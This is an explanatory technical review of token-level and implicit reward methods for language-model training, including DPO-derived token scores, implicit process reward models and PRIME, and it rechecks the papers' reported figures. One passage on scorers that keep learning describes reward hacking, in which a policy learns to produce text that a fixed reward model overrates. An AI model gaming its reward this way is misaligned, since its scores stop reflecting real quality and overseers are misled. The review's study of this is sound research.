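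This count is too low for long answers, because a prefix can fall below the threshold at any of the H positions. With two tokens, ten positions and ξ = 1, an unlucky learner needs ten trials, while the formula gives four. Multiplying by H corrects the bound, which is still far below A^H. The argument's more serious limitation is that it assumes exact token rewards. The log-ratios of a DPO model are estimates from labels on whole answers, and a wrong estimate could make the learner discard the best answer.

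Experiments are consistent with the theory. When Zhong and colleagues trained on fractions of the data, RTO matched PPO's performance with about one eighth of the data. RTO also kept improving as they added more data, while PPO soon levelled off.

### Token rewards on mathematics and code

RTO has shown less benefit on mathematics. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and compared several methods. RTO and PPO both solved 73.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, RTO reached 18.0% and PPO 17.0%, a difference of about five problems. DPO alone reached 20.1%.

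Jin and colleagues keep RTO's rewards but change how PPO uses them. Their method splits each answer at tokens the policy gave a probability below 5%, because such tokens often begin a new step. It averages the PPO loss within each span, then gives extra weight to high-loss spans, which are broadly those whose tokens have low advantages. This is meant to make the model more reliable on problems that differ from its training data.

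One version of the method raised the MATH-500 result to 22.4%. The same reweighting without RTO's token rewards reached only 14.2%, so reweighting and token rewards worked much better together than either did alone. Another version, tested with Qwen3-8B, scored 40.5% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, 2.7 points above RTO, but supervised fine-tuning had reached the same score without reinforcement learning. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be chance.

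### Feeding the scores back into preference training

A DPO model's token scores can also guide a second round of DPO, without reinforcement learning. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one DPO model and computes its implicit reward r̂ for each token in the training pairs. It then trains a second model with a modified DPO loss that multiplies each token's log-ratio by 1 + αr̂ in the preferred answer and by 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. If α is 0.5 and r̂ is 0.4, the token has a weight of 1.2 in a preferred answer and 0.8 in a rejected one. The second model therefore learns most from tokens that the first model scored high in preferred answers or low in rejected ones.

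With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preference labels from the automatic judge PairRM, TGDPO raised the uncorrected win rate from 41.7% to 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.4% to 34.3% on Arena-Hard. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, TGDPO stayed at 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while ordinary DPO dropped to 30.7%.

The theory behind the weights is weaker than the one behind DPO, because the unknown normalising terms no longer cancel when each token has its own weight. Zhu and colleagues drop the remaining terms, arguing that they don't change which of two policies fits a given pair better. That is true for one pair, but training averages over many, and the dropped terms affect how much each pair counts.

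TGDPO also treats tokens with log-ratios above zero as preferred and those below zero as dispreferred. In earlier work, Rafailov and colleagues trained a reference model to imitate the preferred summaries, then found that the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during DPO, even as the gap between them grew. Log-ratios also average below zero on text that the reference model wrote, and Zhu and colleagues sampled their training answers from the reference model. So a token in a good answer can have a negative log-ratio without being a bad token.

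The exact token scores may not matter much. Zhu and colleagues took them from two DPO models that won 34.8% and 41.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. The resulting TGDPO models won 42.8% and 43.9%, and both won 34.3% on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues regard this as robustness, which is useful in practice, but it is unclear how much of the gain depends on identifying the right tokens. Shuffling each answer's weights among its tokens would test this directly.

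### Scores that change during training

TGDPO takes its scores from one finished model. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue that fixed scores go out of date because the tokens with large log-ratios change during training. They followed 200 examples through 15 checkpoints of a DPO run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When they ranked tokens by the absolute value of the log-ratio, only 56% of the top tokens were the same early and late in training.

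The paper's own method, Se-DPO, turns the log-ratio into a learned weight called token credit. In a separate run, this credit changed even more over training. Its correlation with the final credit started at 0.493, and the top 20% of tokens early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the final top 20%. Two random selections of that size would share 20% on average.

A log-ratio can also be large because the reference model is unsure what comes next, rather than because of a learned preference. An unsure model spreads its probability over many tokens, so a small shift in probability can produce a large ratio. Raising a token from 2% to 3% gives a log-ratio of 0.41 before multiplying by β, while raising one from 90% to 91% gives 0.01. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's score varied over the second half of training and compared this with the reference model's entropy, a standard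 measure of its uncertainty. The rank correlation was 0.86, though the relationship was weaker for tokens with large scores. This could help explain why earlier researchers found high credit on punctuation and line breaks.

To reduce this noise, Zhao and colleagues look for the token weights that minimise the variance of the total score while preserving a fixed amount of signal. If token t has true reward r_t and noise variance σ_t², the best weight is proportional to |r_t|/σ_t². Neither quantity is known, so a small neural network computes the weight from the current log-ratio and the reference model's entropy. Training uses equal weights for about the first 4% of steps, then updates the network and the language model together using the same preference loss. No one labels which tokens matter, so the credit reflects whatever weighting helps fit the preferences.

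Se-DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, and on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%, with labels from another automatic judge, ArmoRM. Answers grew about 20% longer on AlpacaEval 2, but the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 38.2% to 47.4%. A version that froze the credits after the first 4% of training gained far less, but this is a harsh test of fixed credit because the scores are least settled that early. TGDPO is a fairer comparison because it uses scores from a finished model, and it beat Se-DPO on some benchmarks with smaller models.

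Se-DPO did worse than DPO on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, with an average of 6.9 compared with 8.2. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO averaged 7.4 and DPO averaged 8.0, and Se-DPO scored 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.5 for reasoning. Better results on general requests are therefore poor evidence that token credit identifies sound reasoning steps.

### What a model can learn about steps from preferences

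A preference may have little to do with reasoning. In one UltraFeedback pair, the prompt asks whether a hyrax or a dog has two hands. The preferred answer explains that neither has hands. The rejected answer reaches the same conclusion, but it also thanks the user, says the question may not be coherent and proposes a better one. The preference therefore probably rests on directness, length or tone. Token scores trained on such pairs measure what the judge liked. In another pair that might be a correct fact or a valid step, but the label doesn't record the reason.

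The DPO loss also limits what a model can learn about a particular step from a pair of answers. If both answers begin with the same steps, the log-ratios of those steps cancel, and the label provides information only about what comes after the answers diverge. A pair that diverges at a false algebraic rule is therefore informative about that rule. But when two answers differ from the first word, the model can attribute the difference to almost any part of them.

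Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that training can separate the scores of two complete answers while leaving the scores of their openings almost equal, even though the openings differ in quality. To measure that difference, they cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had models complete them and scored the results with a reward model. The quality differences appeared early in the answers and then grew more slowly.

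Their remedy is to cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. This raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 12.9% to 24.7%. The cut also removes length as a clue to which answer people preferred, so the gain may not come from scoring openings better. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the Arena-Hard rate fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

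Labeling answers by correctness avoids judgments of taste, but it doesn't guarantee good token scores. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to translate questions into database queries. They ran each query and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. When the training answers contained only the final query, DPO reduced the accuracy of six of the ten models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy peaked during training and then dropped, while the average implicit reward of the model's own answers kept rising. The share of queries that wouldn't run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one of these failed queries, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data had an exceptionally high reward.

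When Liu and colleagues added written reasoning before each query, DPO improved all ten models. The implicit reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now rose with accuracy and levelled off when accuracy did. The labels still recorded only whether the final query returned the right result, but the model now had reasoning steps to spread the credit over.

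## How is a model trained on final answers turned into a step scorer?

Pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, as Liu and colleagues did with database queries, requires a model to produce both for the same problem, which it may not do if the problem is very easy or very hard. Yuan and colleagues' method can also learn from a single answer marked right or wrong.

Training starts with two copies of one language model, a fixed reference π_ref and a trainable π_θ. With r_θ(y) again standing for β times the log-ratio of the whole answer y, the cross-entropy loss on that answer is

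L = −[ l log σ(r_θ(y)) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r_θ(y))) ].

The label l is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The preprint leaves out the minus sign at the front, and minimising the formula without it would teach the model to prefer wrong answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the correct sign in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

Every score starts at 0. Training then raises the log-probability of each token in a right answer and lowers it for each token in a wrong one. Every token within an answer is pushed equally hard, so it takes many answers to separate good steps from bad ones. For a step that is common in both right and wrong answers, the increases and decreases largely cancel, while a false rule that occurs mostly in wrong answers keeps losing probability.

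Three other losses fit the same form. DPO compares the scores of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) also uses such pairs, but its loss depends on each answer's own score as well as the contrast between the two. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) takes single answers and compares each score with a baseline estimated during training. All three use the model only through r_θ, so Proposition 3.1 applies to each, and the step scores are computed the same way.

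Cross-entropy has a difficulty that DPO avoids. The trained model's probabilities must add up to one, so it can't give a high score to every right answer. Averaged over the reference model's answers to a problem, the ratio π_θ/π_ref is exactly 1. If half of those answers are right, the ratio for the right ones averages at most 2. With β = 0.05, their average score is at most 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035, and σ(0.035) is only 0.51. Reaching 0.9 would take a ratio of about e^44, which is possible for a few memorised answers but not for right answers in general. So σ(r_θ) is not a usable estimate of the chance that an answer is right, though r_θ can still rank answers, because the scores of wrong answers can fall far below zero.

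### From step scores to one score per answer

Yuan and colleagues rank complete answers by their lowest step score, which can give a different order from ranking by the total score that the loss trains. For example, if one answer has step scores of +0.4, +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2, and another has +0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, the first has the higher total (0.4 compared with 0.1), but the second ranks higher because its lowest score is −0.05 compared with −0.3. How a model divides its total among the steps can therefore change which answer ranks first.

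### The best-of-N experiment

The training set had about 33,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated eight answers to each, and the labels came from comparing each answer with the known solution. The same Llama model was both the reference and the starting point for training. The value of β, 0.05, was chosen by experiment.

For the test, three generators each produced 4, 16 or 64 candidate answers to every problem in MATH-500. With a single attempt, Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 9.6% of the problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 44.6% and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 63.2%. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each scorer picked a correct answer from 64 candidates, and then the average over all nine combinations of generator and number of candidates.

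| Scorer | Training labels | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | right–wrong pairs | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | right–wrong pairs | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | single answers | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | single answers | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | sampled step labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
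| AutoPSV, retrained | step labels from a verifier | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | step labels, other data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | step labels, other data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
| Untrained Llama 8B | none | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

The fairest comparison is with Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, which Yuan and colleagues retrained on the same problems and answers. AutoPSV first trains a verifier on outcomes and then uses it to label steps. The DPO model beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points, or about 13 problems in 500. The cross-entropy model beat it by 0.6 points, or three problems, which could easily be chance. KTO did worse than Math-Shepherd, so the preprint's statement that all four versions beat the baselines is too strong. The best and worst of the four losses differed by 4.7 points, more than DPO's lead over Math-Shepherd.

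Adding candidates sometimes lowered accuracy. With the 70B generator, the cross-entropy model picked a correct answer for 70.6% of problems when choosing from four candidates, but for only 67.2% when choosing from 64. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer rates too highly.

Three open ORMs averaged 46.6% to 46.9%, but they were trained on different data. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ORM (one with an added output layer) trained on the same answers, so it can't show whether defining the score as a log-ratio is better than computing it with that layer.

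Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model, is another demanding baseline. On average, the cross-entropy and KTO models did worse than majority voting. Yuan and colleagues then combined the two methods by summing the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest sum. This beat either method alone, and cross-entropy became the best of the four losses. Its scores evidently contain information that vote counts lack, even though selecting answers by score alone works poorly.

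### What the method saves and what it costs

Yuan and colleagues found that collecting data and training took 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy model. Counting rollouts alone gives a factor of 80 for a ten-step solution. The measured factor is probably lower largely because continuations from late steps are short.

The version that Yuan and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 keeps the 33,000 problems and the 38.8-fold figure. In its abstract, as in the preprint's, they describe the saving as using less than 1/38 of the training data. However, the ratio compares computation, since both models learned from the same problems and answers.

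Part of the saving is lost when the scorer is used, because each candidate has to pass through two models. When 7B Mistral generated the candidates, best-of-N took about 50% more GPU time with an implicit PRM than with an ordinary one, counting both generation and scoring. With the 70B generator, the increase was only 10%, because generation took up most of the total time. The method therefore adds the smallest percentage of GPU time when a small scorer judges a large model's answers.

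### Which training data helped

Adding answers per problem helped more than adding problems. DPO did poorly with only two answers per problem because they were often both right or both wrong, which left no right–wrong pair to train on. Two independent attempts at a problem form such a pair at most half the time. Cross-entropy could use every answer, and it improved all three generators even with one answer per problem.

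Yuan and colleagues also found that keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem raised the cross-entropy average from 48.4% to 49.0%, while balancing only the dataset as a whole lowered it to 47.8%. This fits the limit on scores described above. When an easy problem has mostly right answers, training pushes the model to give many high scores, which it can't do all at once. Balancing the whole dataset doesn't prevent this.

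Several other changes to the data did not improve the DPO model. The preprint's averages for these tests don't match the individual results, so the figures here are recomputed from the nine results in each row, with 50.4% as the starting point.

| Change to the DPO model's training | Average of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| Add general requests from UltraFeedback | 50.2 |
| Add coding problems | 49.9 |
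| Replace half the answers with ones from the base Llama model | 49.9 |
| Remove answers that overlap heavily | 48.2 |
| Add a second stage with step labels | 50.1 |

Most of these differences amount to one to three problems. Removing overlapping answers caused the clearest loss, but it also shrank the dataset. Yuan and colleagues found that the resulting model performed close to one trained on a similar amount of data, so near-duplicates seem to be about as useful as other answers.

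### Why extra step labels did not help

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table: adding the second stage, which trained on step labels, did not raise accuracy. In that stage, Yuan and colleagues used labels from their version of Math-Shepherd to train the model to raise the implicit reward of good steps and lower that of bad ones. The result suggests that the implicit rewards were not missing information that these labels contained.

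Yuan and colleagues caution against concluding that step labels are useless, because sampled labels are noisy and another training algorithm might have used them better. The loss they print for this stage is a third reason for caution, because it depends on the absolute value of each step's reward. Minimising it would push a bad step's reward no lower than zero, and would make a good step's reward more negative if it began below zero. This may be a misprint, like the missing minus sign, but if the code followed the formula, the experiment did not use the training objective that the text describes.

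Better labels might also have changed the result. The test used no human judgements of steps, and it measured only the choice of final answers, a task that outcome labels already suit well.

### Scoring without the reference model

Dropping the reference model removes the extra computation at scoring time. A step's score is then β times its log-probability under the trained model. Without the reference, the DPO model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.2% with the 70B generator and 64 candidates, and fell from 28.8% to 27.8% with Mistral. Leaving the reference out of training as well gave an average of 50.3%, almost the same as the original.

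Yuan and colleagues justify omitting the reference model by treating it as a uniform distribution, whose log-probability is a constant that cancels when answers are compared. But that log-probability is constant per token, so it cancels only between texts of equal length. The theory therefore doesn't support the shortcut, even though it worked in these tests.

The result for the untrained Llama model suggests why it worked. Using that model's log-probabilities as step scores gave an average of 45.8%, compared with 39.1% for single attempts by the three generators. DPO training raised this to 50.4%. About three fifths of the gain over single attempts therefore came from preferring answers without a very improbable step, before any reward training. At 64 candidates, the untrained model trailed the DPO model by only 1.2 points with the 70B generator but by 10.4 points with Mistral, so training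 mattered far more for the weakest generator.

A strong reference model can even make it harder to choose among finished answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that a good step may have a high probability under both models, which gives it a small log-ratio despite its quality. They consider this useful in reinforcement learning, because it avoids further training on steps the model already handles well.

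### Good scorers that solve fewer problems

The scorers are still language models, so Yuan and colleagues also tested them on solving MATH-500 problems. The original Llama model solved 45.2%. Training lowered this to 25.8% for the DPO model, 28.6% for the cross-entropy model and 35.6% for the NCA model. Only the KTO model improved, to 46.6%, although it was the worst at scoring steps.

This result matters for Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of the step scores, which relies on an optimal policy. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^20, or about 485 million. It would solve almost any problem the reference model solved even occasionally.

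A model whose accuracy falls by 19 points is far from that policy, so only the weaker guarantee of Proposition 3.1 applies. Accuracy may have dropped because DPO lowered the probability of both right and wrong training answers, as Rafailov and colleagues had seen with summaries. The lost probability must go to other text, much of which may be bad. The model can still rank ordinary answers, because a scorer only has to compare text that another model wrote.

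### Results on newer models

Later comparisons are less favourable. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes an implicit PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with cross-entropy, β = 0.05 and the lowest-step rule. On MATH-500, it averaged 49.6% across three generators and candidate counts of 8, 32 and 64. Majority voting averaged 50.2% and Math-Shepherd 53.8%, which reverses the original order.

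Most of the gap came from Mistral's answers. As the number of candidates grew from 8 to 64, the implicit PRM's accuracy fell from 19.0% to 17.6%, while Math-Shepherd's rose from 24.6% to 33.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, the implicit PRM was slightly ahead on average.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the reversal. Yuan and colleagues trained on answers that the reference model had written. The newer test used Math-Shepherd's own dataset, which contains other models' answers, and it multiplied Math-Shepherd's step scores instead of taking the lowest. The team that ran the newer test also has a competing method. Even so, the result shows that the advantage over Math-Shepherd depends on the setup.

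It also gives a stronger baseline for the original experiment, because it reused Yuan and colleagues' samples from Mistral and Llama 8B. Majority voting over 64 Llama answers was right on 63.2% of problems. The best scorer in the original table got 57.0% with Llama, although the two papers may have graded answers differently.

*SCAN* (2025) compared released models and found little difference between implicit PRMs and a PRM trained on denoised, sampled step labels. Each model scored the same eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Over four benchmarks, the implicit models EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2 averaged 68.3% and 69.2%, and the step-label PRM averaged 69.1%. The step-label PRM used 101,000 training examples, compared with 463,000 and 693,000 for the implicit models. The implicit models' labels are easier to collect, but that advantage is smaller if the models need several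 times as many.

Gao and colleagues repeated the training with the competing losses on four newer or smaller models. For each problem they sampled five answers and kept one right and one wrong, so cross-entropy had balanced data. The table shows average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. Q-RM is an explicit reward model that learns from answer pairs. The last column shows results for their own method, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM).

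| Base model | Cross-entropy | DPO | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

DPO's lead over cross-entropy mostly disappears here, which suggests that the lead was due in large part to the balanced pairs in the original experiment. Neither loss consistently outperforms the explicit model. The log-ratio is a competitive way to build an outcome scorer, but these results give little reason to think it is better than an explicit model.

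### Choosing answers and scoring steps

The lowest-step rule makes best-of-N results depend partly on the step scores, but a scorer could still produce perfect results without evaluating the reasoning. Suppose it gave every step a score of zero except the last, which it scored +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The lowest score would be 0 for every solution with a right answer and −1 for every solution with a wrong one. Best-of-N would then select a right answer whenever the candidates included one, even though an algebraic error in the third step would still score zero.

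Gao and colleagues show that this is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. IPVRM applies the outcome label to every prefix of an answer, not just the whole answer, and divides each prefix's summed log-ratio by the prefix's length. The loss can therefore give more weight to early or late prefixes. With Qwen3-0.6B, extra weight on late prefixes raised average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 46.5%, while extra weight on early prefixes lowered it to 43.1%. The order was reversed on ProcessBench.

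## What happens when the rewards are learned during reinforcement learning?

A scorer like Yuan and colleagues' learns from answers written by one version of a model. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so its new answers look less and less like the scorer's training data. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) therefore train the scorer alongside the model. Their method, PRIME, can do this without extra labelling because an implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning on mathematics or code already produces. A scorer trained on step labels would need new ones every time the model changed.

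### One round of PRIME

PRIME begins with three copies of one language model: the policy, the scorer π_φ and a frozen reference model π_ref. In the main experiment, that model is Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which the team made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked answers. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems.
2. A program grades them. A mathematical answer gets 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and a piece of code gets the share of tests it passes.
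3. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The scorer and the reference model read the remaining answers, and each token gets the score β log(π_φ/π_ref), with β = 0.05.
5. The scorer trains on the same answers and their grades, using the cross-entropy loss that Yuan and colleagues introduced.
6. The algorithm combines the token scores and the grades into an advantage for each token.
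7. The policy trains on those advantages with PPO's clipped update.

In the first round, every token scores zero, so the process signal appears only as the scorer learns from the policy's successes and failures.

The filter helps train both the policy and the scorer. If all four answers to a problem get the same grade, the policy can't learn anything from comparing their grades, and many such problems would also give the scorer unbalanced labels. Filtering made training noticeably steadier even when Cui and colleagues used only outcome rewards.

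In step 4, the scorer computes the token scores before it trains on the current answers. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring the answers after step 5. The new scores were more accurate, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

### The advantage formula

For token t of an answer y with T tokens, the advantage is

A_t = Σ_{s=t}^{T} γ^{s−t} [r_φ(y_s) − b] + [r_o(y) − b_o].

The terms are:

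- r_φ(y_s) is the implicit process reward of token s.
- b is the average token score in the other three answers to the problem.
- γ is a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later tokens if it is below 1.
- r_o(y) is the grade of the whole answer.
- b_o is the average grade of the other three answers.

The second bracket is ordinary RLOO and is the same for every token. The sum before it covers only the current token and those that follow, so it differs from token to token. Cui and colleagues calculate the two parts separately because mixing raw token scores with grades can make training unstable.

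Suppose a three-token answer is the only correct one of four, so its outcome part is +1. Its tokens score +0.02, −0.05 and +0.01, and b is −0.01. Subtracting b gives +0.03, −0.04 and +0.02. With γ = 1, the sums from each token to the end are +0.01, −0.02 and +0.02, so the advantages are 1.01, 0.98 and 1.02. The second token gets the least credit, as it should. But the first token, which scored highest, gets less credit than the third because its sum includes the second token's negative score.

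The formula also makes credit depend on length. With γ = 1, the process part for the first token equals the answer's length T times the gap between its average token score and b. If that gap is 0.001, the first token gets +0.5 in a 500-token answer and +1.0 in a 1,000-token answer. For the same size of gap, longer answers therefore gain more when their average score is above b and lose more when it is below it.

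### Results on mathematics and code

After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 28.8% for the starting model and a reported 36.9% for RLOO with outcome rewards alone. However, the seven individual scores that Cui and colleagues give for RLOO average 38.1%. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, PRIME's gain over RLOO is 2.9 points instead of 4.1, and outcome rewards alone account for about three quarters of PRIME's improvement over the starting model.

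The team repeated the comparison with three other algorithms, again at 240 steps. The averages below use the corrected RLOO figure.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards alone | With PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 | +2.9 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | +1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | +1.7 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | +3.6 |

PRIME helped in all four cases, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation. But these averages vary a lot between checkpoints. PRIME with RLOO scored 36.8% after 80 steps and 36.5% after 160, then rose 4.5 points in the next 80. Some of the benchmarks are also very small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a rise from 13.3% to 20.0% means two more correct answers. When scores were averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, which gives a steadier measurement, PRIME led by 17.3% to 15.4% on the AIME and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC, an easier competition.

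The lead persisted with more training. Cui and colleagues report an improvement of 3.7% over outcome rewards alone in a run of 800 steps, and of about 4.4% with 16 answers per problem instead of four. The main PRIME run reached 43.9% after 592 steps.

The scorer's loss function and size made little difference. In a short test, the DPO loss gave 32.4% and cross-entropy gave 32.3%, so the team kept cross-entropy, which uses less memory. With a 7B policy, scorers of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters gave averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. One might expect the largest scorer to help most if PRIME's gains depended on a sophisticated judgement of each step, but a single run at each size can't settle whether they do.

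### Fewer steps, but slower ones

PRIME needed only 40% as many steps as RLOO to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 28% longer (680.3 seconds compared with 530.7), although the paper reports 24%. Nearly all the extra time went into updating the scorer. With 40% as many steps, each taking 1.28 times as long, PRIME reached the same reward in about 51% of the time, which supports the paper's claim that it was twice as efficient.

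The saving depends heavily on the implementation. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement*, reran PRIME from the same starting model, also on eight A800 GPUs. They measured 1,068 seconds per step for PRIME and 272 for GRPO. PRIME spent 475 seconds per step scoring the answers and 382 on updates, compared with 76 on updates for GRPO. At these speeds, PRIME would take about 57% longer than GRPO overall even if it needed only 40% as many steps.

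PRIME fares much better against methods that sample extra answers to find out which steps helped. One such method, VinePPO, estimates the prefix value by having the policy continue from intermediate points. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.1B model with each method for 96 steps. PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8% on MATH problems, while VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4%. The test shows that learned scores are a much faster substitute for sampling, but it doesn't show how much either one added because it didn't include a run with outcome rewards alone.

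Training with PRIME also improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 steps. The extra time per step fell to about 18%, because generating such long answers takes up most of a step. DeepScaleR, an earlier project with the same model and data, used 1,040 steps for the corresponding stage, but it scored slightly higher on the AIME, at 33.9% compared with 32.1%. The PRIME team had to estimate DeepScaleR's training curve from a published figure.

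### Why the scorer has to keep learning

A policy trained against a fixed reward model often learns to write more text that the reward model overrates. Such text is rare in the reward model's training data, so training has not corrected the error. The score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Cui and colleagues compared three implicit process reward models (PRMs) during reinforcement learning. The first started as a copy of Eurus-2-7B-SFT, and the team trained it during the run. The other two started from EurusPRM, a version of the same model already trained on 500,000 answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The team froze one of these and kept training the other. At intervals, they paired right answers with wrong ones and checked how often each PRM rated the right one higher.

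The frozen scorer started with high accuracy but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while both scorers that kept learning improved. The learning EurusPRM also produced a better policy than the frozen one. The plain copy produced the best policy of all, even though it started without any training to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The last result is surprising, since EurusPRM had already been trained on half a million examples. Cui and colleagues suspect the source of those examples was the problem, because the plain copy had learned only from the policy's own answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that advance training is itself harmful. A scorer trained beforehand on answers from Eurus-2-7B-SFT would have been a fairer test.

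The accuracy curves also don't show why the frozen scorer failed. The policy may have exploited the scorer's errors, which would be reward hacking, or it may have moved to answers that were harder to rank. Fresh labels help in both cases.

Continually updating the reward model can also fail. Gao and colleagues updated their reward model, IPVRM, during reinforcement learning with Llama-3.2-1B. Without any balancing of right and wrong answers, its accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. Giving more weight to whichever outcome was rarer for each problem was enough to stabilise the reward model.

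### Does the scorer work as a reward or as a baseline?

Cui and colleagues tested two ways of using the same scorer. Let v_t be the sum of the token scores before token t, which serves as an estimate of the prefix value. In the baseline version, the algorithm subtracts this estimate from the grade:

A_t = r_o(y) − v_t.

In the reward version, it adds the scores of the current and all later tokens to the grade:

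A_t = r_o(y) + Σ_{s=t}^{T} r_φ(y_s).

Cui and colleagues compared variants of REINFORCE with γ = 1, so these leave out the averages over other answers. Plain REINFORCE averaged 36.0%, compared with 36.6% when the implicit PRM served as a baseline and 37.8% when it served as a reward. An ordinary critic, as in PPO, averaged 35.8%. They conclude that an implicit PRM is more useful as a reward model than as a value model.

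A line of algebra shows what separates the two versions. The scores from token t onward equal the score of the whole answer, r_φ(y), minus the scores before token t. The reward version is therefore

A_t = r_o(y) + r_φ(y) − v_t,

which is the baseline version plus r_φ(y). That extra term is the same for every token in the answer.

In the two-token example, the tokens of the wrong answer AB scored +0.263 and −0.620, for a total of −0.357. Their advantages are 0 and −0.263 in the baseline version, and −0.357 and −0.620 in the reward version. In both versions, the second token's advantage is 0.263 lower than the first's.

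So the differences in credit between an answer's tokens are the same in both versions. If the 1.2-point difference between the versions is real, it comes from adding a learned score for the whole answer, not from dividing credit more finely.

Subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prefix changes how noisy the update is but not its average direction, because the effects on all the possible next tokens cancel out. So on average, the reward version pushes the policy in the same direction as plain REINFORCE would if it gave every token the single reward r_o(y) + r_φ(y). The equivalence is exact only for unclipped updates on answers sampled from the current policy, and PRIME makes four clipped updates per batch. Its default RLOO form also subtracts b once for every remaining token, so the total subtracted depends on the answer's final length and not only on the prefix.

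A learned score could help even when the true grade is already known, because it can separate answers that have the same grade, for example by favouring right answers that resemble other right answers. It may also just widen the gap between right and wrong answers, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Cui and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would add r_φ(y) to the grade and drop the token scores.

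The same algebra weakens one argument for PRIME. Cui and colleagues describe the token scores as potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. That guarantee requires the potential to end at the same value for every answer. Here the potential ends at r_φ(y), which differs between answers, so the extra reward can change which policy is best. The baseline version meets the requirement but was less successful.

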